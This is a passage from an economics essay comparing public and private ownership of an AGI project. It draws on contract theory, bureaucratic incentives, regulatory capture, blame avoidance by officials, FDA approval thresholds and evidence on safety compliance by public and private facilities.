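In the model, the government buys the service on behalf of everyone the service affects. AI labs sell mostly to businesses and consumers, which changes the private owner's incentives. Hart and colleagues show that a private supplier would behave perfectly if competition were strong and customers could judge quality for themselves. A lab's customers can tell whether an AI model writes good code, but they have no good way to tell whether it might help someone build a biological weapon, and most victims of such a weapon would not be customers.

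Buyers will therefore pay for alignment research that makes a product more obedient and useful, but not for research that only makes a rare disaster less likely. If nobody paid the private owner in the example for improvements that only reduce the risk of disaster, the private total would fall from 5 to 2 in the mild case, below the public total of 2.7. A state laboratory would do better on this point only if its government valued such research and was willing to reward it.

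Governments ignore outsiders too. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that a US national project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population from ownership and influence. Congress would have ample reason to fear a disaster that killed Americans along with everyone else, but less reason to worry about risks that fall mainly on other countries, such as a cyberweapon that escapes control abroad.

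Self-interested politicians complicate the choice further. Hart and colleagues show that corruption leads politicians to privatize too much, because a company will pay a large bribe for a prison it can keep and profit from, while a future warden will pay little for a job the next official can take away. Patronage leads them to keep too much in public ownership, because they can use public payrolls to reward supporters. Overstaffing may even raise quality, and Hart and colleagues suggest this is why some European state airlines had excessively good service. In an AGI laboratory, patronage could pay for extra safety staff, as slack could, if politicians chose to create those jobs.

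Shleifer later argued more strongly against state ownership in *State versus Private Ownership* (1998). He said public ownership makes sense only in the narrow circumstances where cost cuts do serious damage that contracts can't prevent, innovation matters little, competition and consumer choice are weak, and suppliers don't care much about their reputation. Reputation matters because a firm that hopes to win another contract has a reason to behave well on its current one. He thought patronage weakens the case for state ownership even where all four conditions hold.

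AI doesn't fit this list well. Innovation matters enormously, which favors private labs, and reputation probably restrains them from releasing products that often fail in embarrassing ways. Reputation does much less to stop them from risking a disaster that has never happened, because a lab can take that risk every year and still build an excellent reputation. The damage to a lab's reputation also comes too late to help if the first disaster is irreversible.

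Hart and colleagues have a separate argument for public armed forces that applies more directly to AGI. If a private company owned a country's nuclear weapons, it could threaten to withhold them in an emergency, or even to use them, unless the government paid. A government can dismiss a general whom it suspects of treason, but it would have to wait for a company to break its contract, and by then it might be too late. One of Aschenbrenner's objections to private AGI is based on the same fear. Yet public control doesn't remove the danger, since generals sometimes stage coups, and an AGI could make a coup easier for whoever controls the project.

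### Owners and staff who care

The private owner in the model cares only about money. In *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (2001), Besley and Ghatak consider a project that benefits both parties, whoever owns it. They conclude that the party who values those benefits more should usually own the project, even if the other party does all the investing.

Their example is a school that only the government knows how to improve, at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity. If the government owns the school, the charity knows that officials would complete any improvement they had already paid for, so it contributes nothing and the government doesn't invest. If the charity owns it, the charity needs the government's help to finish the work, so the two split the total benefit of 6 equally. The government then gets 3 for an investment of 2, so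 it invests.

Applied to AGI, this reasoning favors ownership by whoever cares most about avoiding a disaster, which could be a government or a nonprofit. Besley and Ghatak would let a purely commercial firm own the project only if its expertise mattered sufficiently more than the government's contribution. An owner who cares about quality for its own sake also cuts costs less recklessly, so a company sincerely committed to safety would weaken the case for nationalization.

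The evidence for the theory is mixed. Kusterer and Schmitz tested it in a laboratory experiment with 480 participants (*Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*). Their results support the general theory that ownership affects investment but cast some doubt on Besley and Ghatak's particular conclusion. Müller and Schmitz (2017) show that government ownership can be best even when a charity cares more about the public good, if the two must pay transaction costs before they can bargain (*Optimal ownership of public goods in the presence of transaction costs*).

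Staff, as well as owners, can care whether a project succeeds. In Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), workers who believe in an organization's mission put in more effort for smaller bonuses. Suppose that a project's success is worth 0.5 to the employer and 0.3 to a researcher who has no attractive alternative. The best bonus for the employer to offer is half the difference, or 0.1. The researcher's effort equals the bonus plus the value the researcher places on success, or 0.4. If a new administration changes the mission so that success is worth only 0.1 to the researcher, the best bonus doubles to 0.2 but effort falls to 0.3.

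A public agency is especially exposed to this problem, because an election can replace its leaders faster than its staff turns over. Committed staff also resist change. In an AGI laboratory, this resistance might protect careful testing from an impatient president, but it might equally defeat an attempt to slow the project if most staff had joined to build AGI. Bonuses would not necessarily solve this. Ghatak (2026) notes in lecture slides on mission-driven organizations that performance pay in healthcare often backfires, and safety work is at least as hard to measure as medical care.

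### Bostrom's two vetoes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes an open global investment model, in which one or more private companies would develop AGI and sell shares to investors around the world, including rival governments. The host government would set safety rules and could block the development or sale of dangerous systems, but it would promise not to nationalize the companies or impose punitive taxes on them. Bostrom describes the result as "a kind of dual veto", because a project would need the support of both the company and the government.

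The Hart-Shleifer-Vishny model can be used to estimate the value of a second veto. If every cost cut and improvement needs both sides' consent, and the government can't replace the company, the two bargain over the whole net gain and the company gets half. This is the same as public ownership with an irreplaceable manager. In the example, the total is 3.2 when harm is severe, which is higher than under either public or private ownership, and 4.7 when harm is mild, slightly below the 5 under private ownership. Besley and Ghatak similarly find that joint control can work best when the party who cares less about the project has the more important contribution to make. This could describe a commercial lab working with a worried government.

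These results require the government to know about each cut before it can object, but a company doesn't have to disclose that its testers have become less thorough. Bostrom recognizes that ordinary regulation would be too slow for fast-moving AI, so he suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials embedded in the company, or a standing oversight board. However, closer supervision makes the company's private ownership matter less, and he accepts that investors might then need extra protection.

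Bostrom's protections for investors could also discourage the government from using its veto. He wants political and economic elites to own shares so that they will oppose confiscation, and he suggests spreading data centers across several countries to make confiscation harder. But shareholders who would fight nationalization would also have a reason to fight a long safety pause. A company with some of its assets abroad could more easily resist its own government, which is the danger Hart and colleagues saw in private nuclear weapons.

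The number of companies matters too, because rival labs may race each other. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than many, but he notes that a government could license a single developer if competition proved too dangerous. That would make it easier to pause, but it would also leave the government dependent on one company for a technology it considered vital. The government and the company could each veto a decision, but this would offer no protection if both wanted to go faster.

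## Theory: control by legislators, presidents and contractors

In Bostrom's plan, either of two parties could stop a project. A state-run AGI effort would answer to many more, including the president, both chambers of Congress and their committees, the budget office and the military. Nearly all shareholders want their company to be worth more, whatever else they disagree about, but a government's many principals have no such common aim.

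Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, gives several reasons to expect governments to offer officials weak financial incentives and rely more on oversight. A company can tie an executive's pay to earnings or the share price, but an agency usually has several goals, and the law rarely says how to weigh them against each other. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, has to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry, and no formula defines "reasonable". Most agencies also have no close rival to compare them with, and their goals can change after an election. On oversight, Tirole cites an estimate that managers of American weapons programs must spend 30 to 50 percent of their time defending the programs inside the Defense Department and Congress.

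### Milestones and safety

Weak incentives can be good for safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study workers who divide their attention between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. Their first example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, and who therefore drills basic skills at the expense of curiosity and writing. They assume that workers will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. On a fixed wage, workers don't mind how they divide that work, so they divide it as the employer wishes. A bonus for one task gives them a reason to favor that task instead.

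Suppose the director of an AGI laboratory will work 10 hours a day for a fixed salary, and the value of the work is the hours spent on capability multiplied by the hours spent on safety, so a capable model that nobody has tested is worth nothing. If the government asks for an even split, the director produces 5 × 5 = 25. If Congress then adds a bonus for capability milestones, the director might work 12 hours, spend them all on capability and produce 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task, here safety, is essential in this way, it is best to pay no bonus.

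The result is weaker for directors who care about safety, because a director who personally feared an accident would keep testing despite the bonus. But a fixed salary doesn't remove every reward for capability. A milestone that brings a larger appropriation or a White House ceremony has much the same effect as a bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies. An employer can use rules to make the competing task less attractive, which works even if nobody can measure the neglected one. An AGI project could, for example, bar its capability teams from starting a training run until testers had finished with the previous model. The employer can also split the jobs, giving the measurable tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone on flat pay. A separate testing division would fit this advice, but one person at the top would still answer for both divisions, and a capability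 team working for bonuses would have a reason to withhold time and information from the testers.

### Careers and vague missions

Officials on flat pay still want promotion, re-election or a good job in industry. *The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models officials who work hard to look talented. In the model, incentives weaken when an agency has several missions, and weaken further when outsiders are unsure which missions it is pursuing.

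Tirole's earlier paper describes how this can happen. Suppose an official's results equal talent multiplied by effort. If everyone expects officials to ignore a task, results on that task reveal nothing about talent, so nobody pays attention to the results and officials gain nothing by working on the task. If everyone expects officials to work on it, the results do reveal something about talent, so officials try hard. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. Tirole gives the example of a defense program officer whose superiors care whether programs start and keep going. The officer has little reason to watch costs, and the superiors learn little from the cost figures.

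An order to build AGI safely contains two tasks, building it and keeping it safe, and officials could easily focus on the first. Everyone can see a capable model, but a year without an accident may be due to care or luck. Tirole also shows that if untalented officials would fail at both tasks, one success is enough to prove talent, so officials do best by putting all their effort into one task. They will balance the two only if the people judging them demand success at both.

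Confusion about the mission reduces officials' effort, because outsiders who don't know which goal an official was pursuing give less credit for success and less blame for failure. A secret AGI project with vague orders might therefore be slow as well as careless.

Tirole quotes James Q. Wilson's warning that an agency with a strong mission gives "perfunctory attention, if any at all" to other tasks. Wilson's examples include diplomats who take little interest in embassy security. Safety could be neglected in the same way at a laboratory whose staff see their mission as building AGI.

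Professional standards may help, since Dewatripont and colleagues find that professionalization gives an agency a sense of mission. According to Tirole, lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission emphasize the legal side of a case and economists the economic side, perhaps because each group wants to impress its own profession. AI safety testers could also work for the respect of other testers, but far fewer of their peers would see their work if it were classified.

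### An election deadline

Officials concerned about their careers have a reason to seek successes before an election. Suppose an official must decide whether to launch an AI system just before a vote or wait six months. A success is worth 10 to the official before the vote but only 4 afterwards, when a successor may get the credit. An accident has a value of −200, and six more months of testing would reduce its probability from 4% to 2%. The public values success at 10 whenever it comes.

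| | Launch before the vote | Wait six months |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an accident | 8 | 4 |
| Official's score | 10 − 8 = 2 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Public's score | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

The official launches, although the public would rather wait. The official cares about the accident just as much as the public does. Waiting would reduce expected harm by 4, but the official would lose 6 in credit.

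If the accident were larger and cost 2,000, the official would score −70 by launching and −36 by waiting, and would prefer to cancel the project. So an election alone would not make a selfish but well-informed official gamble on a catastrophe. But if the official believed the risks were only 0.4% and 0.2%, the scores would return to 2 and 0, and the official would launch. Nobody can measure such risks confidently for AGI, so an official who wants to launch will easily find a low estimate.

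Elections can also delay a launch. If an accident would happen before the vote and therefore count as a loss of 400 for the official, launching would score −6 and waiting would still score 0. The pressure to hurry is strongest when the benefits are immediate and the harm would come later, as it might with an AI system whose flaws take months to appear. Executives face similar pressure before a share sale, but unlike a president facing an election, they can postpone the sale.

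### Rules that outlast a government

Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that the fear of losing power also affects how politicians design agencies. A coalition that creates an agency knows that its opponents may one day run it. According to de Figueiredo's *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001), Moe expected the coalition to protect the agency with detailed laws, professional staff who resist interference, limits on political oversight and a larger role for the courts. These protections also restrict the coalition itself and can leave the agency badly designed for its work.

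Opponents usually have a say in the design too, and they may want the agency to fail. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the chapter, lists some of their demands, such as rights to appeal and delay decisions. Presidents then add controls of their own. Moe's examples include the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Labor imposed awkward requirements to act on the agency because it feared future governments, and business obtained a fragmented structure in exchange for compromise.

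A coalition worried about AGI might write a list of required safety tests into law. American laws are hard to pass and therefore hard to repeal, so the list would probably remain in force even under a later president who wanted to move faster. It might also remain in force after people discovered that the tests missed the most dangerous behavior. A coalition that wanted speed could just as easily write an exemption from outside review into law. Both kinds of rule would be easier to remove in a parliamentary system, where the majority can usually change the law at will.

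de Figueiredo objects that Moe treats political uncertainty as if it were always the same. In his model, two groups compete for power again and again. If each expects to be in and out of office, they may leave each other's programs alone to avoid retaliation. If one group usually wins, only the weaker group protects its programs, during its rare spells in power. This sort of restraint depends on there being many future rounds. A party that expected the first AGI to settle the contest for good would have much less to fear from retaliation.

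### Capture by contractors

Stigler's classic account of capture, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), concerns regulated industries rather than contractors. It argues that industries generally acquire regulation and that the regulation operates mainly for their benefit. The gains go to a few firms, while the costs are spread over everyone else. If a contractor gets an extra $1 billion from 150 million taxpayers, each of them pays less than $7. The contractor can afford lobbyists and campaign contributions, but hardly any taxpayer will find it worthwhile to learn about the contract. Legislators who refuse to grant such favors antagonize wealthy firms and gain few votes.

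The argument applies less well to catastrophic risk. People have little reason to organize over $7, but strong reason to organize against a project they think might kill them. Secrecy would therefore matter more to an AGI contractor than the risk being widely shared.

Stigler thought that politically powerful industries usually prefer protection from new rivals to cash subsidies, because newcomers would share the subsidies. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. A centralized AGI project could offer its contractor the same protection through a ban on frontier training elsewhere, and national security would be a respectable justification for the ban.

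Stigler's statistical evidence was mixed. As his theory predicted, states in the early 1930s set looser truck weight limits where farms had more trucks and where trucks were less of a threat to railroads. His results on occupational licensing were much weaker, and over half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that the evidence of political distortion is overwhelming, but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

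*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988, published as an article in 1991) explains capture through information. In its model, a firm knows its costs, an agency sometimes discovers them, and Congress relies on the agency's report. The agency can't forge evidence, but it can pretend to have found nothing.

Suppose the firm would make a hidden profit of 100 if Congress stayed ignorant. It can reward helpful officials, perhaps with jobs after they leave government, but a favor worth 1 to an official costs the firm 2. The firm could therefore offer favors worth up to 50 for silence, and Congress would have to pay officials 50 to report the truth. Congress could also reduce the hidden profit by reimbursing more of the firm's costs instead of paying a fixed price. If that brought the profit down to 40, a reward of 20 would be enough. Laffont and Tirole recommend combining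 rewards with reimbursement, although a firm that gets its costs back has less reason to be efficient. A reimbursed AGI contractor, much like a public manager with a soft budget, would save time but no money by skipping a test.

The model also shows why some lobbies are more powerful than others. An agency's power comes from its ability to hide information, so groups that gain from secrecy have more influence than groups that want disclosure. If an AI model failed a safety test, the contractor, the officials who had promised a launch date and the legislators whose districts hosted the data centers might all want the result hidden, and their pressures would add up. Safety campaigners would want the result published, so they would have no reason to reward officials for hiding it.

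Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress is honest, which they admit is a simplification. They suggest that the captured "agency" could also stand for an agency and its congressional oversight committee acting together, with the rest of Congress uninformed. They find that stronger lobbies make it more attractive for Congress to refuse any project that isn't cheap. A government that depended on one contractor to win an AGI race would find it hard to make a threat of refusal believable.

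### Checks from divided control

Having several principals can also make a project's managers more careful. Tirole uses a model of a large public investment, such as a space shuttle, to explain why governments give ministries conflicting goals. Suppose the finished project is worth 80 and should cost 20 to start and 50 to complete, but careless management raises the first cost to 60. The total of 110 is more than the project is worth, but once the 60 is spent, a government that weighs only the remaining cost will pay 50 more to get 80. Managers who foresee this have little reason to keep the first cost down.

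Now suppose that after an overrun, the decision passes to a finance ministry that cares only about money, and that the project would return only 30 of its value as money. The ministry would refuse to spend 50, so the managers have a strong reason to control the first cost.

An AGI project could use a safety board in the same way. A failed test would transfer the decision to the board, whose members get no credit for a launch before the vote and would choose to wait in the election example. Tirole notes that the second body needs some independence from the head of government, who might otherwise take the decision back. In his model, the transfer of control also depends on something verifiable, but a laboratory might never report a failed safety test. A finance ministry alone could make the project more dangerous, because managers who fear cancellation over costs may cut testing first.

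Elections provide another check. If contracts are short, a new administration can end its predecessor's corrupt deals. But a contractor that expects to lose its contract soon has little reason to invest in work that pays off later, which would include a lot of safety research. Tirole also values journalists, independent judges and official advocates for groups that lack a strong lobby, because they can reveal information that an agency would rather hide. In a classified project, most of that work would fall to the few legislators and inspectors with access.

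## Experiments and surveys: blame and caution among officials

Legislators, judges and journalists restrain officials largely by blaming them when something goes wrong. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains (a "negativity bias"). Avoiding blame can lead officials to pass over the choice with the best expected results. They may keep an awkward subject off the agenda, find a scapegoat, pass the decision to someone else, or join whichever side is winning.

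Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes how fear of blame affects what officials tell the public and how they design organizations. Hood doesn't think blame is all bad, because it can help establish who is responsible for what.

A simple rule describes the incentive. An official approves the release of an AI system when:

chance of an accident × blame for the accident < blame for delay

Suppose the chance of an accident is 2% and an accident would bring an official 100 units of blame, so the expected blame from approving the system is 2. If delay brings only 1 unit, the official delays the system. If fear of a foreign rival raises the blame for delay to 5, the official approves the same system on the same test results. The highest risk the official will accept rises from 1% to 5%.

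The rule doesn't include the harm itself, which matters to the official only if it brings blame. Blame is limited because an official can lose a job only once. If a catastrophe killed a thousand times as many people but brought only three times the blame, an official with a rival to fear would accept up to a 1.7% chance of it. If blame rose in proportion to deaths, the same official would accept at most a 0.005% chance.

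### Who gets the blame

Officials can also lower the blame they expect by giving the work to someone else. *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 1,000 people in England. Participants saw photographs of dangerously worn streets in an imaginary town, and almost all agreed that the streets were terrible. The researchers then randomly split the participants into four equal groups, gave each group different information about who managed the repairs, and asked how much the local politicians were to blame.

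| What people learned about the repairs | Average blame of politicians (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.4 |
| Politicians manage them | 80.6 |
| A unit inside the local government manages them | 76.4 |
| A private company manages them | 77.9 |

Politicians who managed the repairs themselves got about 5 points more blame than those whose role was unknown. Handing the work to an in-house unit removed about 4 of those points. Hiring a company removed fewer than 3, a drop that could easily be due to chance. James and colleagues may be right to suggest that people who distrust private firms in public services blame politicians for hiring one. But the effects of the two options differ by only 1.5 points, which is too little to show that either protects politicians better.

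Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in the original Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea. This time, contracting out did reduce blame, although blame-shifting generally worked less well in East Asia. Marvel and Girth (2015), in *Citizen Attributions of Blame in Third-Party Governance*, found mixed support for the idea that contractors and longer chains of command protect politicians from blame. In a survey experiment in *Private Contracting and Citizen Attitudes Toward Local Government*, people were more likely to blame the local government for a contractor's failures than to praise it for a contractor's successes.

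The larger replication deserves more weight than the original, so a president probably could escape some blame by having a contractor build AGI. But the effect may be too small to change many decisions. A drop of 4 points from 80.6 is about 5%, which would reduce the expected blame in the earlier example from 2 to 1.9. Potholes are also a poor stand-in for a national emergency, when party loyalty may affect blame more than delegation does. James and colleagues cite research on Hurricane Katrina in which people tended to blame officials from the party they opposed.

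Elected officials also blame the managers below them. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, Nielsen and Moynihan gave elected officials data on public services, and the officials held managers more responsible only when the results were bad. The head of an AGI laboratory could therefore expect blame for a failed safety test but little credit for a thorough one.

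### Risk-taking by public employees

Buurman, Delfgaauw and colleagues (2012), in *Public Sector Employees*, tested the common assumption that government attracts cautious staff, using a choice between real rewards. After completing a long survey in 2000, 2,662 Dutch employees could take a gift certificate, a lottery ticket or a donation to charity, each worth 25 guilders (about €11). Among private employees, 48% chose the lottery ticket, compared with 35% of public employees. After adjustment for sex, education, income and other characteristics, public employees were still 6.6 percentage points less likely to choose the lottery ticket, about half the original gap.

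Public employees were no more generous on average than private employees. New public-sector recruits gave to charity more often than private-sector recruits, but the difference disappeared after a few years and later reversed. Many public employees felt underpaid, and those who did were much less likely to donate. If an AGI project relied on its staff's public spirit to make up for civil-service salaries, that spirit might wear off.

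Buurman and colleagues acknowledge that their study measures only a willingness to take a little extra risk. Private employees may already face more risk at work, for example. The public group also included teachers and hospital staff, and a choice about a lottery ticket is weak evidence of how a senior official would treat a risk to other people.

*Risk aversion and public sector employment* (Chang, 2023) examined much larger stakes, the savings and property of 6,276 South Korean employees from 2000 to 2017. Public employees already held safer assets than other employees when they started work, and the gap stayed roughly constant. So the gap seems to exist mostly because cautious people choose government jobs, rather than because the jobs make them cautious. *Individual Risk Aversion and Public Sector Socialization* (Lee, Wang and Tai, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from German data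 for 2008 to 2018. Long public service may make people more risk averse, but only slightly.

The evidence on decisions at work is less favorable to the stereotype. Bozeman and Kingsley (1998), in *Risk Culture in Public and Private Organizations*, asked managers whether their colleagues and superiors took risks and encouraged others to do so. Whether an organization was public or private did little to predict the answers. Managers reported less risk-taking where there was more red tape, where promotion depended little on performance and where elected officials were heavily involved. They reported more where the mission was clear and top managers trusted their staff. Chang also cites a 2019 experiment in which public managers were no more risk averse than private ones, and sometimes less so.

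*Publicness and micro-level risk behaviour* (Weißmüller, 2022) helps to separate the effect of a public-sector setting from the traits of the people who work in it. Across 22,800 choices, telling people that a decision belonged to the public sector didn't automatically change how they handled risk and delay. However, Weißmüller found that public employees overestimated risks and were more willing to wait for rewards than the general population.

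A state-run AGI effort could not count on this caution if it hired most of its researchers from today's AI companies, since they would bring their existing attitudes. Its leaders would then have to encourage caution through how they organized the work. Bozeman and Kingsley's survey linked red tape and attention from politicians to caution, and a clear mission to risk-taking. An AGI project would have plenty of red tape and political attention, but an order to beat China would also give it an unusually clear mission. The survey shows only correlations, so adding red tape would not necessarily make a reckless laboratory careful.

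### Lopsided blame in drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can err by approving a drug that doesn't work and has side effects, or by rejecting one that works. Officials are more likely to be blamed for the first error, because patients harmed by a bad drug can complain to Congress, while patients who die for lack of a rejected drug usually never know that it would have saved them. If officials respond to this imbalance, they are likely to reject too many drugs.

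A standard drug trial allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the threshold that would minimize expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lax.

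Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in an earlier working paper with the same title. They score harm from 0 to 1, where 1 is death, and assume a new drug is as likely to work as not. Side effects score 0.07 for every drug. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, so rejecting a good drug harms each patient about ten times as much as approving a bad one. Prostate cancer scores 0.05, slightly less than the side effects.

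Their best trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients taking the drug and another 1,027 in a comparison group. In that trial, a useless drug has a 27.9% chance of approval, and an effective one has a 1.2% chance of rejection. If the FDA held the same trial to the 2.5% standard, their formula gives an effective drug about a 19% chance of rejection, and the expected harm from wrong decisions would be almost five times as high.

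Across 25 of the deadliest diseases, the best threshold was looser than 2.5% for 20 and stricter for five, including diabetes and breast cancer. This only partly supports the theory of lopsided blame, because a regulator who feared only approving bad drugs would be too strict with every disease. A simpler explanation is that regulators apply one conventional number regardless of the stakes. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that drug trials borrowed such numbers from other industries, particularly manufacturing. But officials who fear blame also have a reason to follow convention, because it is hard to attack someone for using the usual standard. The calculations can't show whether regulators keep the number out of habit or fear of blame, and the results would change if side effects were worse for some drugs than for others.

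The FDA has begun to rely less on the traditional method. It issued guidance in 2010 on Bayesian trials of medical devices, which combine new results with earlier evidence to estimate how likely a treatment is to work, but waited until 2026 to issue similar guidance for drugs, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). The new guidance is a non-binding draft, and a commentary, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), points out that the first approach it offers still judges a trial by the chance of approving a useless drug.

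Applied to AGI, the method of Isakov and colleagues would set a threshold far stricter than 2.5% if wrongly approving a system could kill millions of people, while wrongly rejecting it would delay some useful products. Officials who fear approving something dangerous more than rejecting something useful would then be closer to the right answer than they are with cancer drugs.

But in an AGI race, officials might be blamed more for delay than for taking risks. The FDA has no foreign rival whose success would expose its delays, although review deadlines and emergencies, such as the one behind the 2020 vaccine decision, can put pressure on it to act quickly. In an AGI race, everyone would see a rival's breakthrough, but few people outside the laboratory would know what risks its officials took to stay ahead.

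### Caution at an AGI laboratory

The main safety benefit of blame avoidance is slower release, which gives testers more time and other institutions time to prepare. This benefit is greatest for a public release, which has a date and usually a named official who approved it. Starting a larger training run, or letting an AI system do more of the laboratory's own research, may attract no outside attention. Fear of blame would do little to slow those decisions, even if they were the most dangerous ones.

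The same fear gives officials a reason to hide bad news. Suppose that reporting a failed test would certainly bring 10 units of blame for delay, while hiding it would leave a 2% chance of an accident. Even if the cover-up doubled the blame for the accident to 200, the expected blame for hiding the test would be only 4. A purely self-interested official would report the failure only if the blame for an accident after a cover-up were more than 500, or if someone else was likely to reveal the test. Punishing failed tests harshly would give officials more reason to hide them, so a laboratory would do better to punish the concealment instead.

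A survey of 950 public-sector managers supports this advice. The managers described making "defensive" decisions, in which they chose an option that protected them from criticism over the best one. According to the Max Planck Society's *Play it safe!* (2019), a negative attitude to mistakes and a lack of open communication encouraged such decisions. However, the managers were reporting on their own behavior, and people who dislike their workplace may describe both it and their decisions more harshly.

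Box-ticking also protects officials from blame. If an official can show that the laboratory completed every required test, critics may halve the blame for an accident, say from 100 to 50. With a 2% chance of an accident, that lowers the expected blame from 2 to 1. A difficult search for unknown dangers that halved the chance of an accident would lower the expected blame just as much, but the paperwork is easier to finish on time.

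Some officials avoid blame by refusing to decide. *Defensive Administration*, by Battini and Decarolis, describes public officials who do nothing, or avoid useful decisions, because they fear personal losses. The effect on safety depends on the default. A reluctant official will keep a system contained if releasing it requires a signature, but will let a training run continue if stopping it requires an order. An official who stops a run for a false alarm will also have an expensive mistake to explain. A rule that paused the run automatically after a worrying result, and required a signature to restart it, would put the official's caution to better use.

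Delaying an AI system that would protect people can also lead to deaths, as delaying a good drug can. A laboratory might hold back a model that finds flaws in hospital software because criminals could misuse it, while other criminals exploit the same flaws without it. The officials would face an inquiry if their model caused an attack, but probably not if a model they withheld could have prevented one. They could reduce this problem by giving the model to trusted defenders first, although they would still have to accept some blame if it leaked.

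## Statistics: safety under public and private ownership

City-owned and company-owned power plants or hospitals may do the same work under the same safety laws. Researchers can compare how often each kind of owner breaks those laws or harms people, which is better evidence of conduct than officials' survey answers. The comparison is fair only if both kinds of owner face similar conditions.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's theory of ownership predicts that private owners will do well on whatever a contract specifies and may cut corners on the rest. Several studies test one or both parts of this prediction, but none concerns a research laboratory.

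### Violations of air and water rules

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities under two American laws. The Clean Air Act data cover 3,102 power plants (11% government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18% government-owned) from 2000 to 2011. The Safe Drinking Water Act data cover 4,277 water utilities (89% government-owned) from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. The comparison adjusts for size, state, year, past violations and local conditions such as poverty.

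| Type of violation | Average for all facilities | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air rules | 11% of facilities | 9% more likely |
| Serious breach of air rules | 5% of facilities | 20% more likely |
| Unsafe water or missing treatment | 0.15 per utility per year | 14% more |
| Missed water tests or reports | 0.69 per utility per year | 29% more |

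The gaps are consistent but small in absolute terms. A public water utility would have one more health violation than a private one about every 50 years, and one more missed test or report about every five or six years. Missed tests are probably the better measure of management, because water quality also depends on the river or aquifer a utility has to use. They are also more worrying for an AGI project, because an outside supervisor would depend on the laboratory's own tests and reports.

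Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gap to politics. A private utility can usually recover the cost of compliance from its customers, while a public manager has to persuade elected officials to raise prices or find the money elsewhere. A public agency also has less to lose from violations. A fine on a city falls on the same public the regulator is trying to protect, and no regulator could realistically put the US Navy out of business for polluting.

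Public facilities may also have harder jobs, since governments often serve places that companies avoid, and the adjustments account for only part of this. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air data to include all kinds of large polluters, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water systems by Wallsten and Kosec (2008) concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro think its detailed results broadly agree with theirs.

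Davies and Probst's *Regulating Government* reports that two-thirds of the major facilities in significant breach of the Clean Water Act are public. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of all major facilities are public. The paper also describes the Energy Department's nuclear sites as the country's worst hazardous waste problem. Those sites resemble a secret AGI project more closely than a city waterworks does, but they have no private equivalent for comparison.

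### Penalties for violations

Public agencies might break the rules more often, or regulators might punish them less when they do. Konisky and Teodoro have weaker evidence for the claim about punishment. Among facilities that broke air rules, public ones were about 1% less likely to receive any sanction, which is not a statistically significant difference, and about 20% less likely to receive a financial penalty, which is. Public water utilities were about 3 percentage points less likely to face formal action, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Konisky and Teodoro still count this gap as support because their data cover nearly every utility of the size they studied. Complete records rule out an unrepresentative sample, but chance could still have affected which cases regulators pursued in the four years studied.

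Government agencies probably pay fewer fines than private firms, partly because the law limits what one part of a government can do to another. The study doesn't show that lenient penalties cause the additional violations. If the main problem is that public managers can't get money for compliance, a larger safety budget would help more than a tougher regulator. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations, study finds* (2015), Konisky recommends stronger incentives and practical assistance, and says privatization is "not the only solution". A well-funded AGI project would have less excuse for missing tests than a small town's waterworks, but it would also be much harder to fine.

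### Ambulances in Stockholm

Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, studied ambulances in Stockholm, where patients are assigned to public or private providers almost at random. A county-owned provider runs some of the ambulances, and companies that won contracts at auction run the rest. Patients can't choose between them, and dispatchers generally send the nearest available ambulance, whoever owns it.

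Knutsson and Tyrefors analyzed more than a million ambulance visits from 2009 to 2016, comparing patients who called from the same area of about 190 by 140 meters. Within an area, whether a patient got a public or private ambulance depended mostly on which was free. The two groups of patients differed significantly on only two of 36 characteristics, about as many as expected by chance. Without this matching, the result would have been the opposite, because private ambulances served younger and healthier people, who died less often.

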